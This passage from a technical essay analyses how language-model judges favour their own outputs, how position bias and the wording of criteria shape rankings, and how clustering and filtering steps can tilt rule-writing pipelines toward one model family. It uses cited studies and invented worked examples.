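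If the judge compares every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the rules in the same order as their number of wins. Bradley-Terry is more useful when a pipeline can run only some of the comparisons. Ranking 200 rules involves 19,900 pairs, or 39,800 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders, while direct rating takes 200 verdicts. Ordinary sorting methods would need far fewer comparisons, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that they are unreliable here, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

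*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in language models' verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and traced them partly to position bias. Comparing every candidate with one fixed baseline gave inconsistent rankings, while comparing all the candidates with one another and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gave steadier ones. But the Bradley-Terry model doesn't resolve a cycle. If A, B and C each beat the next by 20 to 10, all three have 30 wins and equal strengths.

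### Self-preference in rubric checks

A checklist seems to leave little room for a judge's preferences, since each verdict concerns one stated criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families answered the same prompts and then judged all the answers.

The main measure builds on the idea of harmful self-preference. A judge makes a false pass when it marks a criterion as met although the answer fails it. The false-pass rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met, and the paper compares two such rates:

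ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

Other models in the judge's family do not count as unrelated. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio indicates self-preference.

A program can check the criteria on two of the three benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas. For LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the criteria were 5,685 tests on 177 problems, and the judge had to say whether the code passed each test. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria, many of which are subjective. Its reference judgment was a majority vote of five models, one from each family.

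Self-preference persisted even when a program could check the criteria. On LiveCodeBench, 8 of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, 11 had ratios above 1, but only 2 of them clearly. On HealthBench, 6 had ratios clearly above 1, and 4, including both Llama models, had ratios clearly below 1.

GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. The ratio covers only failed tests, and GPT-5's own code failed just 337 of the 5,685 tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those 337 failures, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. The 128 mistakes are only about 0.2% of its verdicts on all twelve models' code, so they barely affect its accuracy. They would raise its own pass rate by about two percentage points if it made no mistakes in the other direction.

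Part of the ratio probably arises because strong models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore also looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 12.3 against the largest Qwen model. Both ratios are still large, but they are based on 209 and 247 tests, and the 95% interval for the Claude comparison runs from 3.1 to 12.8. Some of the false passes may also come from GPT-5 misunderstanding the problem rather than from favoritism.

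A low ratio can mislead as well:

| Judge and benchmark | False passes, own answers | False passes, unrelated models | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, LiveCodeBench | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LiveCodeBench | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5, HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, IFEval | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 | 2.8 |

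The small Gemma model looks almost fair on IFEval because it passed nearly everything. Its false-pass rate for unrelated models was 95.8%, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04. Llama 4 Maverick has a much lower ratio than GPT-OSS, but the difference between its two rates is larger. The difference is more useful for a shortlist because it determines how many extra passes a judge's own rules receive. If GPT-5's HealthBench rates carried over to rules that fail two criteria each, GPT-5 would wrongly grant about 17 passes per 100 of its own rules and 11 per 100 rules by unrelated models.

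Self-preference on HealthBench could still change a close ranking. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. The paper's headline figure of up to 10 points comes from the smallest Gemma model, which was the least accurate judge on this benchmark. The two larger Gemma models scored themselves 1 to 2 points lower than their general leniency would predict.

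Pombal and colleagues report that criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. Their regression supports this only in part. HealthBench labels each criterion by the theme of the conversation and by the quality the criterion tests. Under the communication theme, the odds of overestimating an answer rose about 6.5 times more for the judge's own answers than for others, but the interval runs from 1.1 to 38. When the researchers grouped criteria by the quality tested, "communication quality" showed no more self-preference than accuracy. A criterion like "clearly worded" could plausibly invite more bias than a factual one, but the evidence is weak.

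Criteria that describe a fault, such as "is overly verbose", produced slightly more self-preference than criteria that describe a merit. A checklist for rules might therefore work slightly better with the criterion "is specific" than with "is vague".

### Comparing the formats

Pombal and colleagues had the nine open models judge IFEval answers by the same criteria in several formats. Self-preference was markedly worse in pairwise comparison than in rubric checks or direct rating, where it was about equal. The researchers suggest that a judge can identify its own text more easily next to another model's. This fits St. Amand and colleagues' finding that models recognize their own text better when they see two texts side by side.

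The gap may be larger than it looks. When a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, the researchers recorded a tie, and a tie counts as overestimation if the answer should have lost. This affects the judge's own answers and other answers alike, which pulls the pairwise ratio toward 1.

The direct-rating result needs more caution because the judges estimated what fraction of the listed criteria an answer met, which is close to a checklist, instead of giving an overall impression. A model that rates a rule's quality from 1 to 10 has much more freedom, and this experiment doesn't show how biased its ratings would be.

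When judges checked criteria one at a time, 88% to 98% of their overestimates of their own answers turned a loss into a tie rather than a win. If judges shortlisted rules this way, self-preference would mostly bring their own rules into a tie for the last places on the shortlist. Having the same judge break those ties by pairwise comparison would bring back the format with the most bias.

Newer models also favor themselves when they rank a whole list. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then scored all eight anonymous answers on five criteria and ranked them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked it. A shift of that size could move the fourth of eight candidate rules into a shortlist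 of three.

All eight judges favored their own answers, and self-preference persisted when they ranked without criteria. Random ranking probably doesn't explain this, because it would tend to push the strongest models' own answers down toward the middle of the list. In simulated patient consultations, self-preference was about half as large.

Pairwise comparison also seems more vulnerable to irrelevant features in general. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges favor but that do not improve an answer. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of absolute scores. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites evidence that pairwise verdicts agree better with people's, because the judge can compare the two texts directly. A pipeline that switches to ratings may lose some of that agreement.

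### Position bias

Position bias can look like self-preference or hide it. The four judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. A judge with the same bias could pick its own rules in about 78% of comparisons without favoring them, if the pipeline always showed them first. If they always came second, the bias could hide a strong self-preference.

The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. Some changes would happen even without position bias, because judges are inconsistent. To see how many, suppose a judge leans toward one rule and picks it with probability *p* each time, regardless of order. The winner changes if the judge picks that rule once and the other rule once:

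reversal rate = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) = ½ − 2(*p* − ½)²

The squared term cannot be negative, so the reversal rate cannot exceed 50%. It reaches 50% only when the judge is guessing. The limit also holds if *p* differs from pair to pair, because the overall rate is then an average of rates that are each at most 50%.

The 55.4% reversal rate in the four-family experiment exceeds this limit, so independent random errors cannot fully explain it. Most of the excess comes from Gemma. The other judges' rates were 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen, an average of 47.6%. With 1,164 pairs per judge, Yi's rate is only about two standard errors above 50%.

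A judge that ignores content and picks the first option with probability *q* behaves differently. The winner changes whenever it picks the same position twice:

reversal rate = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

This rate is never below 50%. Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88. The rates for Llama and Qwen fit either random error or a mild position bias, so a reversal rate below 50% does not rule out position bias in a judge.

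Judging each pair in both orders cancels verdicts that only follow position, but it also discards real preferences that are too weak to overcome the position effect. Suppose a judge picks its own rule with 90% probability when that rule comes first and 20% when it comes second. It will most likely pick whichever rule comes first both times, in which case the pair counts as a tie. But its odds of picking its own rule are 9 to 1 in one order and 1 to 4 in the other. If position multiplies the odds by the same factor in each direction, the judge's underlying odds are √(9 × ¼) = 1.5, or a 60% preference for its own rule. A pipeline could recover this preference from the judge's probabilities, but not from its verdicts alone.

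Ratings and checklists also have order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' scores depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. When a prompt covers several criteria, their order also affects the results. For most models, randomly reordering the possible scores a few times was enough to reduce the error caused by their order.

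### Criteria for rules

Criteria for judging rules can remain subjective even when they are carefully defined. Bell and colleagues told the people in their study that a clear principle is "interpretable and unambiguous", a fair one treats all affected parties equally, and one with consensus is one that a pluralistic community could reasonably accept. Two careful readers could still disagree about whether "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner" is unambiguous. Some criteria also apply to a whole set of rules. The researchers asked about consensus and coherence only for complete constitutions, and a checklist that covers one rule at a time cannot show whether two rules conflict.

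Detailed definitions can make judges more consistent, but they also influence the ratings. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), models rated political actors first without definitions and then with them. The definitions moved 19% of the ratings by three points or more. One model changed its rating of Israel's Likud party on commitment to liberal democracy from +4 to −3 when given a definition that covered how a party uses power as well as whether it holds elections. The models also agreed more with one another, but the paper notes that they may have converged on the definition's slant instead of the truth. A pipeline could run the same check by scoring its rules for "fairness" once without a definition and once with the full definition.

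*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a criterion, without the answer, predicts judges' verdicts on HealthBench and another benchmark. Some of this predictability is harmless, since most answers meet easy criteria. But if nearly every candidate rule meets a criterion such as "promotes respect", it does little to separate them.

The choice of criteria is more of a concern when a model writes them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared model-written criteria with experts' criteria on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers and found the model-written ones much less useful. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that switching to the human criteria improved judging accuracy by 27% on average. According to the survey, models' criteria tend to reward format and length and overlook feasibility and safety limits. The criteria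 are also fairly consistent within one model but differ considerably between models.

If a model writes both the rules and the criteria, its rules could have an advantage even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a Qwen model writes both, and one criterion is whether a rule mentions uncertainty, which Qwen's rules often do. A judge that applies this criterion perfectly will favor Qwen's rules. The judge's ratio, as Pombal and colleagues define it, would not reflect this advantage, because every verdict is correct.

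One experiment suggests that a judge model does nearly as well with criteria written by another model family as with its own. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a Gemini judge predicted people's choices between generated images. It was right 75.9% of the time without criteria, 77.5% with criteria from a small Qwen model, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 79.2% with its own. The paper says Qwen's criteria closed more than half of the gap between no criteria and Gemini's own, but its figures show just under half (1.6 of 3.3 points). GPT-5's closed almost three-quarters. A pipeline that takes its criteria from another family might therefore lose little accuracy, but the experiment didn't test whether Gemini's criteria favored Gemini's own output.

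### An invented example with six rules

The rules and numbers below are invented. A Qwen judge compares each pair of six rules in both orders, so each rule can win up to ten comparisons. The same judge then checks each rule against five criteria: clear, fair, widely acceptable, feasible, and specific enough to verify. The pipeline keeps three rules.

| Rule | Writer | Pairwise wins | Criteria met |
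|---|---|---|---|
| Say so when a medical answer is uncertain. | Qwen | **8** | **5** |
| Be warm and respectful in every conversation. | Qwen | **7** | 3 |
| Protect users' privacy. | GPT | **6** | **4** |
| Refer questions about medication doses to a pharmacist. | Nurse | 5 | **5** |
| Give a reason for every refusal. | GPT | 3 | 3 |
| Never guess at drug interactions. | Nurse | 1 | 3 |

Bold figures mark the rules that each format keeps. Two rules make both shortlists, but the third is Qwen's rule about warmth in the pairwise ranking and the nurse's rule about doses in the checklist. Every pair appears equally often, so a Bradley-Terry ranking would give the same order as counting wins.

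Suppose the judge preferred the warmth rule to the dose rule in both orders. If it had chosen the dose rule both times, the dose rule would have seven wins and the warmth rule five, and the two shortlists would be identical. So self-preference in one pair could explain the whole difference between the shortlists. But the judge may also have been right to favor warmth, which none of the five criteria covers.

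The checklist can also be biased. If the warmth rule were wrongly passed on one more criterion, it would meet four and tie with the privacy rule for the last place on the shortlist. People would need to compare the warmth and dose rules directly, without knowing who wrote them, to find out which shortlist is better.

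## Clustering, merging and removing duplicates

All six rules in that example reached the judge. Most pipelines merge similar rules first, and a rule absorbed in that step is never scored separately. Removing duplicates requires deciding which proposals count as the same and whose wording will stand for the group. For example, "Admit uncertainty about medical questions" and "Say so if you aren't sure about a dose" overlap, but treating them as duplicates assumes that doses don't need a separate rule.

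### From many rules to one per group

The embedding model first gives each rule its list of numbers, called a vector. The usual measure of how close two rules are is the angle between their vectors **u** and **v**:

cosine similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| × |**v**|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

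The next step groups close neighbors. Inverse Constitutional AI uses k-means, which requires choosing the number of groups in advance. Findeis and colleagues advise against setting this number too low, because good rules may then never be tested. A high number leaves duplicates, so they offer an optional second round of clustering near the end that keeps the highest-scoring rule from each group.

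Bell and colleagues group rules drawn from annotators' reasons by hierarchical clustering, which keeps joining close rules until the remaining groups are too far apart, so the number of groups isn't fixed in advance. Their cutoff is 0.42, and they use 0.3 for a later merge of near-identical rules. They call these similarity thresholds, but the stricter merge has the lower number, which makes sense only if the numbers are distances. Rules with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 could therefore end up in the same group. No such cutoff can distinguish a rule that rewords another from one that adds an important exception.

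The pipeline then needs one rule per group, and the published methods get it in different ways:

| Method | Grouping | What survives from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | k-means | One rule picked at random |
| Henneking and Beger's version | k-means | The rule nearest the group's center |
| Grounded Constitutional AI, stated reasons | Hierarchical | A new sentence that GPT-4.1 writes from the five rules nearest the center |
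| Grounded Constitutional AI, general values | Proportionally fair | The rule nearest the center |

Picking a rule at random from a group gives each rule the same chance, so it favors whichever phrasing the drafting model repeats most. Henneking and Beger instead pick the rule closest to the average of the group's vectors. This is meant to keep out overly specific rules, but it favors typical wording much more strongly. If *m* drafts have almost the same vector and one rule differs, that rule is about *m* times as far from the average as the drafts are. With ten similar drafts, the differing rule has practically no chance of being picked.

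The summary goes further, because it doesn't have to keep any of the original wordings. Bell and colleagues first tried summarizing whole groups, but large groups sometimes produced long principles that just listed everyone's details. They therefore used only the five most central rules and told GPT-4.1 to leave out contextual details. This makes the result easier to read, but it can also remove exceptions to rules, which are often contextual details. The final constitution includes the principle "Emulate the specified style, tone, and character to enhance relevance, authenticity, and engagement," which an annotator seems unlikely to have phrased that way.

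Proportionally fair clustering gives the general values some protection, because it aims to keep different groups of values represented instead of only the largest ones. But Bell and colleagues assumed that each cluster should represent at least three statements when they set the maximum number of clusters, so a concern that only one person raised is not guaranteed to be represented.

A language model can also do the grouping itself. In *Text Clustering as Classification with LLMs*, Huang and He (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo read texts 15 at a time and propose category labels. The model then merged labels that meant the same thing and assigned one to each text. On five datasets, it put 32% to 72% of texts in the right category, compared with 22% to 62% for k-means on embeddings. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model saw a fifth of the true labels as examples.

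Neither approach is reliable enough for us to assume that the texts it groups together belong together. Huang and He also warn that models may not merge synonyms consistently.

### Five people's rules and fifteen drafts

The following example is invented. Five people each write a rule about medical advice, and a model drafts fifteen more. One of the people, a nurse, writes: "Send medical questions to a doctor, unless the person can't get to one." Ten of the model drafts all amount to "Encourage users to consult a qualified medical professional." The pipeline sorts the twenty rules into five groups:

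| Subject of the group | People's rules | Model drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a doctor | 2 | 10 |
| Giving sources | 1 | 3 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 0 | 2 |
| Not frightening people with rare diseases | 1 | 0 |
| Never telling anyone to stop their medication | 1 | 0 |

The nurse's rule goes into the first group because it shares most of its meaning with the others. If the pipeline picks a rule from the group at random, it has a 1 in 12 chance of picking hers. If it picks the rule nearest the center, it will almost certainly pick one of the ten drafts. If a model summarizes the five most central rules, all five will probably be drafts that lack her exception. The model might write "Encourage users to seek professional medical advice where appropriate." This doesn't tell an assistant what to do for someone who has no doctor, although "where appropriate" seems to leave room for the nurse's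 point.

Merging raises the share of human-written rules in this example. People wrote 5 of the 20 original rules, or 25%. After a random pick from each cluster, they will have written 2.4 of the 5 surviving rules on average (2/12 + 1/4 + 1 + 1), or 48%. The share rises because the model repeated itself and merging removed most of the repetition. A pipeline that tracked only this share would record an improvement, even though the exception had probably disappeared.

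Merging can favor a model's text in three separate ways. One is unequal merging, where the pipeline treats some writers' rules as duplicates more readily than others'. Grouping the nurse's rule with the general ones doesn't show this by itself; the pipeline would also have to keep apart two model drafts that differed just as little. An embedding model doesn't write rules, so it has no text of its own to favor, but it might place rules in one writing style closer together than rules in another. A language model that does the grouping could separate rules in its own phrasing more finely than rules in a nurse's.

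The choice of a representative rule for each group can also introduce bias. Choosing at random or taking the most central rule favors whoever wrote most of the group, whether people or models, so this effect is not self-preference. If a language model chooses the best-worded rule from each group, however, its choice is open to the same biases as any other judging task.

The last route is for the model to rewrite the rules. Every surviving rule is then in the model's words, so the result may be more one-sided than a biased choice between its own text and someone else's would be. None of the usual measures of self-preference apply, because the model makes no such choice.

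The groups can also affect the scores, because Bell and colleagues treat a tight cluster of general values as a sign of consensus. In the invented pool, ten near-identical drafts would form a tight cluster and look like strong agreement, although they reflect only one model's habits. The measure is more reasonable in the actual study, where the statements came from many people. But GPT-4.1 had already rewritten them as similar sentences, which probably made the clusters tighter than the people's own words would have.

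### How OpenAI reduced the CoVal criteria

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset that can be used to compare people's own wording with a model's version of it. The dataset contains criteria for good answers, collected from the roughly 1,000 people in OpenAI's collective alignment study. For each prompt, participants rated six prepared criteria from −10 to 10 and could add and rate their own. These criteria apply to a single prompt, so they are narrower than candidate rules, but about as short.

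Language-model classifiers first removed unclear, contradictory or irrelevant criteria, leaving about 15,000 for 986 prompts. OpenAI published these, typos included, as CoVal-full, which averages 15.4 criteria per prompt. It then used a language model, which it doesn't name, and human review to produce a shorter version, CoVal-core. This process rewrote every criterion as something an answer should do or avoid, merged those with the same meaning and adjusted their scores, and selected up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts in CoVal-core have four criteria.

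In one published example, a distinct point survives merging. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, a participant wanted the answer to consider a payment that prevents starvation but doesn't cover all living costs, so that people still have a reason to work. The core version combines this with a more general criterion about work incentives. Its phrase "subsistence-level UBI designs" is more technical than the original but keeps the idea.

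Another example lost more detail. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for an explicit assessment of its effects on gender equality, including possible benefits and harms for women. A second called for the answer to point out patriarchal power dynamics. The core version is only "Mention how polygyny affects gender equality." Other participants had wanted the answer to avoid moral commentary, so the weaker wording may be a deliberate compromise. The published lists don't show whether the model or a human reviewer chose it.

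Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions with 982 people, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Scores based on the full criteria put pairs of answers in the same order as the average human ranking 75% of the time, compared with 76% for the core criteria. Cutting almost three-quarters of the list therefore did not measurably reduce agreement on this test. On the original answers, the figures were 61% and 58%. But average rankings can easily miss the loss of something that only a few people care about, and Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

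They also acknowledge that the models' idiosyncrasies can affect which criteria count as redundant, ambiguous or conflicting. The two versions can't be used to test for self-preference, because there was only one process and no second model to compare it with. Outsiders can still use them to look up which criteria disappeared.

### Value cards and people's consent

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) also used a model to put people's values into words, but each person could correct the result. 500 Americans answered GPT-4's questions about how a chatbot should respond to a contentious question, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about abortion, and about what they paid attention to when they made similar choices themselves. A model then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention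 to, which the participant could edit until satisfied. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

The cards make some false merges easier to spot. One card on "honesty" can be about matching claims to the evidence, another about avoiding misunderstandings, and a third about speaking in line with one's authentic self. A pipeline that had only the word "honesty" would treat all three as duplicates.

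Removing duplicates left the study with 85 values, fewer than one for every five people who completed a card. Merging also affects which values look popular. Among 60 conversations with people who had considered or had an abortion, the most common of 20 values was "Informed Autonomy", at 22%, or about 13 conversations. A slightly stricter standard for merging could have split those conversations between separate values and put a different value first.

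The final product, a "moral graph", keeps similar values separate instead of merging them, and records which one people consider wiser in a particular context. Such a graph could keep the nurse's exception as the wiser value for advising someone who can't reach a doctor, and the general rule for other contexts.

A model still has considerable influence over this step. GPT-4 grouped values that might be related and wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for model bias, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. When shown where their own values had ended up, 89% of participants thought the position was fair. This is good evidence that people accepted the outcome, but the study asked them about a value's position, not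 whether merging had changed its meaning.

### Whether embeddings favor model-written text

The closest evidence on unequal merging comes from search. A dense retriever embeds a question and a set of passages, then ranks the passages by their closeness to the question. Earlier researchers found that these retrievers rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a pattern they named source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four retrievers but noticed that all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a standard search dataset.

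They therefore tested retrievers at different stages of training. Each dataset contained human-written passages and versions of them that Llama 2 had rewritten. The results for one retriever, Contriever, show how much the training matters. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how often the right passage of each kind ranked first:

| Contriever's further training | SciFact: human / Llama 2 | NQ320K: human / Llama 2 |
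|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 / 22.7 | 23.5 / 19.6 |
| MS MARCO | 24.0 / 31.0 | 25.9 / 32.5 |
| The dataset's human-written passages | 26.0 / 30.7 | 41.7 / 14.6 |
| The dataset's Llama 2 passages | 20.0 / 36.0 | 22.1 / 36.7 |

Without further training, Contriever favored human text on both datasets. MS MARCO reversed this. Training on human-written passages led to a strong preference for human text on one dataset and a mild preference for model text on the other. (The paper's headline percentages are twice as large as its printed formula gives, so the raw scores are easier to interpret.)

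Xion and Nejdl conclude that source bias comes from training and isn't inherent in dense retrievers. The Contriever results support this well, but the other MS MARCO results are weaker evidence because the researchers trained those retrievers themselves, and some became much worse at finding the right passage. The score of E5, a general-purpose embedding model, fell from 33.2 to 11.2 on human-written NQ320K passages. The publicly released version of E5, whose training also included MS MARCO, didn't have this problem and still favored model-written text on both datasets.

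The researchers also tested whether retrievers favor familiar wording, as some judges seem to. If retrievers did, the passage with the lower perplexity for the retriever should usually rank higher. This happened about half the time, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on SciFact. But retrievers don't normally predict words, so the researchers had to attach a word-predicting component from another model, and the resulting perplexities may not measure how familiar the wording is to the retriever.

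*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, based on search systems that match words instead of vectors. Across nine datasets, these systems favored the texts whose vocabulary was most like the query's. Model-written text had a more varied core vocabulary but used rare words more sparingly. If something similar happens when rules are compared with one another, the outcome depends on who wrote most of the pool. In a pool of mostly model-written rules, a rare hospital term would set a nurse's rule apart. That could keep her rule from being merged or, if it were merged, make it less likely to be chosen to represent its group.

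None of these results directly measures merging. A retriever compares a question with a passage, while a merging step compares rules with each other, so there is no question that model-written text could be closer to. Bell and colleagues say that any embedding model with similar performance would work in their pipeline. That may be true for accuracy, but the Contriever results suggest that two versions of the same model can treat human-written and model-written text quite differently.

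### A direct test of merging

Neither the papers on these pipelines nor the retrieval studies measure self-preference in deduplication. A test would need to keep the three routes apart.

To test for unequal merging, researchers could collect pairs of rules that people consider different because one contains an exception. Some pairs would be in people's own words, and others would be restated by several models and checked by people for changes in meaning. If an embedding model merged the human-written pairs more often than the restated ones, it would be treating the two kinds of text unequally. To test for bias in the choice of representative, researchers could form groups of five rules with the same meaning, one from each of four models and one from a person. Since each writer contributes one rule per group, an unbiased method should keep each writer's rule a fifth of the time.

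Rewriting needs a slightly different design. Four models and a person would each write a rule with the same exception on 200 issues. Each model would then merge every one of these rules with several general rules, and people who didn't know the writer would check whether the exception was still there. The measure of self-preference follows the column-wise score for judges:

retention advantage = share of a model's exceptions that survive its own merging − average share that survive merging by the other three

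If about half the exceptions survive and the results are treated as independent, 200 issues give a margin of error of roughly 8 points for each model. That is too imprecise to detect a 7-point effect, the average family preference that judges showed in the four-family experiment. With 800 issues, the margin would be about 4 points. The rules written by people matter because all four models might drop a nurse's exception equally often, and the retention advantage would then be zero for every model.

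## How the bias compounds when one family drafts and filters

A judge can favor a model family's rules at several steps in a pipeline, such as scoring them, picking one from each cluster or cutting the list. Small advantages at each step can add up, especially if the same family also wrote most of the candidates. No published experiment appears to have followed rules by several model families through a whole pipeline, so the figures for rules below are calculations, and most of the measurements come from résumés, translations and research ideas.

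### The odds after each filter

Suppose model family A wrote 500 of 1,000 candidate rules, and other models and people wrote the rest. The odds that a randomly chosen rule is A's are 500 to 500, or 1. A filter then passes 55% of A's rules and 45% of the others, leaving 275 and 225, so the odds rise to 275/225 ≈ 1.22. In general,

odds after the filter = odds before × (pass rate of A's rules / pass rate of the other rules)

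The fraction in parentheses is the selection ratio. If A's rules are exactly as good as the others, a fair filter has a selection ratio of about 1, and a ratio clearly above 1 indicates bias.

Three successive filters like this one multiply the odds by (55/45)³ ≈ 1.83, which raises A's share from 50% to about 65%. If A had written 800 of the 1,000 rules, the odds would rise from 4 to about 7.3, and A's share from 80% to about 88%.

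Writing most of the pool can therefore matter more than biased filtering. Raising A's share of the pool from 50% to 80% multiplies its odds by 4, which is about the same effect as seven of these filters. Even if every filter were fair, A would have about 80% of the shortlist.

Odds can also measure the drafter's effect on which subjects the rules cover. In the mock assemblies that Ricaud and Galushko ran, prohibitions and harm took up about 20% of the clauses that DeepSeek and Gemini models wrote, but only about 8% of those that Mistral and Z-AI models wrote. The odds differ by a factor of almost 3, about the same effect as five filters in a row that each favor the subject by 55 to 45.

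The closest measurement of a selection ratio comes from hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was common and had models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write new versions. They then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with a model as the judge. Applicants who had used the judge model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés, which is a selection ratio of 1.23 to 1.60 from a single filter.

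These ratios combine self-preference with a preference for model-written text, because the comparison was with human-written résumés. In comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 strongly favored its own résumés over Llama's, but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own. The higher ratios might therefore apply when a GPT model compares a GPT-written rule with a nurse's, but probably not when it compares one with Llama's. A résumé also gives a judge far more text to react to than a rule does.

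The researchers note that rejections at the first stage of hiring are irreversible. Rejections in most rule pipelines are also irreversible, because a later filter can only choose among the rules that earlier filters kept.

### Strict cutoffs

The selection ratio also depends on how many rules the filter keeps. Suppose a judge's scores for the other rules follow a normal distribution, and A's equally good rules get a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations. With this bonus, A's rules would win about 56% of pairwise comparisons with the others, which is close to the average family preference of 6.7 points in the four-family experiment. If the cutoff is *z* standard deviations above the other rules' average score, then

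selection ratio = [1 − Φ(*z* − 0.2)] / [1 − Φ(*z*)]

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*. The same bonus has a larger effect when the cutoff is stricter:

| Other rules that pass | A's rules that pass | Selection ratio | A's share, starting from 50% | A's share, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.9% | 1.16 | 54% | 82% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 1.40 | 58% | 85% |
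| 1% | 1.7% | 1.67 | 63% | 87% |

This happens because the two groups differ most at high scores. If A wrote half the pool, there are about 1.2 of its rules for each of the others at one standard deviation above the others' average score, and almost 1.8 at three standard deviations. A pipeline that keeps ten rules out of 1,000 selects almost entirely from these high scores.

This result depends on the shape of the score distribution, as an older model of hiring makes clear. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, imagine a committee choosing finalists from two groups with the same distribution of true potential. The committee judges one group correctly but divides its estimates for the other by a bias factor *β* greater than 1. If the disadvantaged group has *α* candidates for every candidate in the favored group, then in a large pool

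odds that the top-ranked candidate is from the favored group ≈ (1/*α*) × *β*^(1+*δ*)

This has the same form as the relation for rules. The odds before selection are 1/*α*, and the selection ratio is *β*^(1+*δ*), where *δ* measures how quickly exceptional candidates become rare.

In the main version of this model, a stricter cutoff doesn't change the selection ratio. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that potential follows a power law, as citations and sales roughly do, so the share of candidates above a level *t* is *t*^(−(1+*δ*)). Doubling *t* then reduces the number selected from each group by the same factor. With *β* = 1.2 and *δ* = 1, the selection ratio is 1.2² = 1.44 at any cutoff above both groups' lowest scores.

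The table below compares three distributions, with the bias set so that all three have the same ratio when half of the other rules pass:

| Distribution of scores | 50% pass | 10% pass | 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Normal | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Evenly spread between two limits | 1.16 | 1.80 | 9.00 |

Ratings from 1 to 5 have a fixed maximum, so they can't have the long upper tail of a power law. Strict cutoffs therefore probably make the bias worse for rules. The 9.00 is an extreme case, because it assumes a bonus can lift a score above the upper limit. On a real scale, many of A's rules would tie at 5, and the result would depend on how the pipeline breaks ties.

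Kleinberg and Raghavan also show how to estimate the bias from past decisions. For example, if a pipeline chooses one rule from an evenly split pool 100 times, and 60 of the chosen rules are A's, the best estimate of the selection ratio is 60/40 = 1.5. This works only if the two groups' rules are equally good.

They mainly asked when reserving a place for the disadvantaged group improves the shortlist. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) extended this question to full rankings in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*.

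### When the ratios don't simply multiply

The formula for the odds holds as long as each selection ratio describes the rules that reach its filter. A ratio measured on an unfiltered pool may be wrong for a pool that another filter has already reduced.

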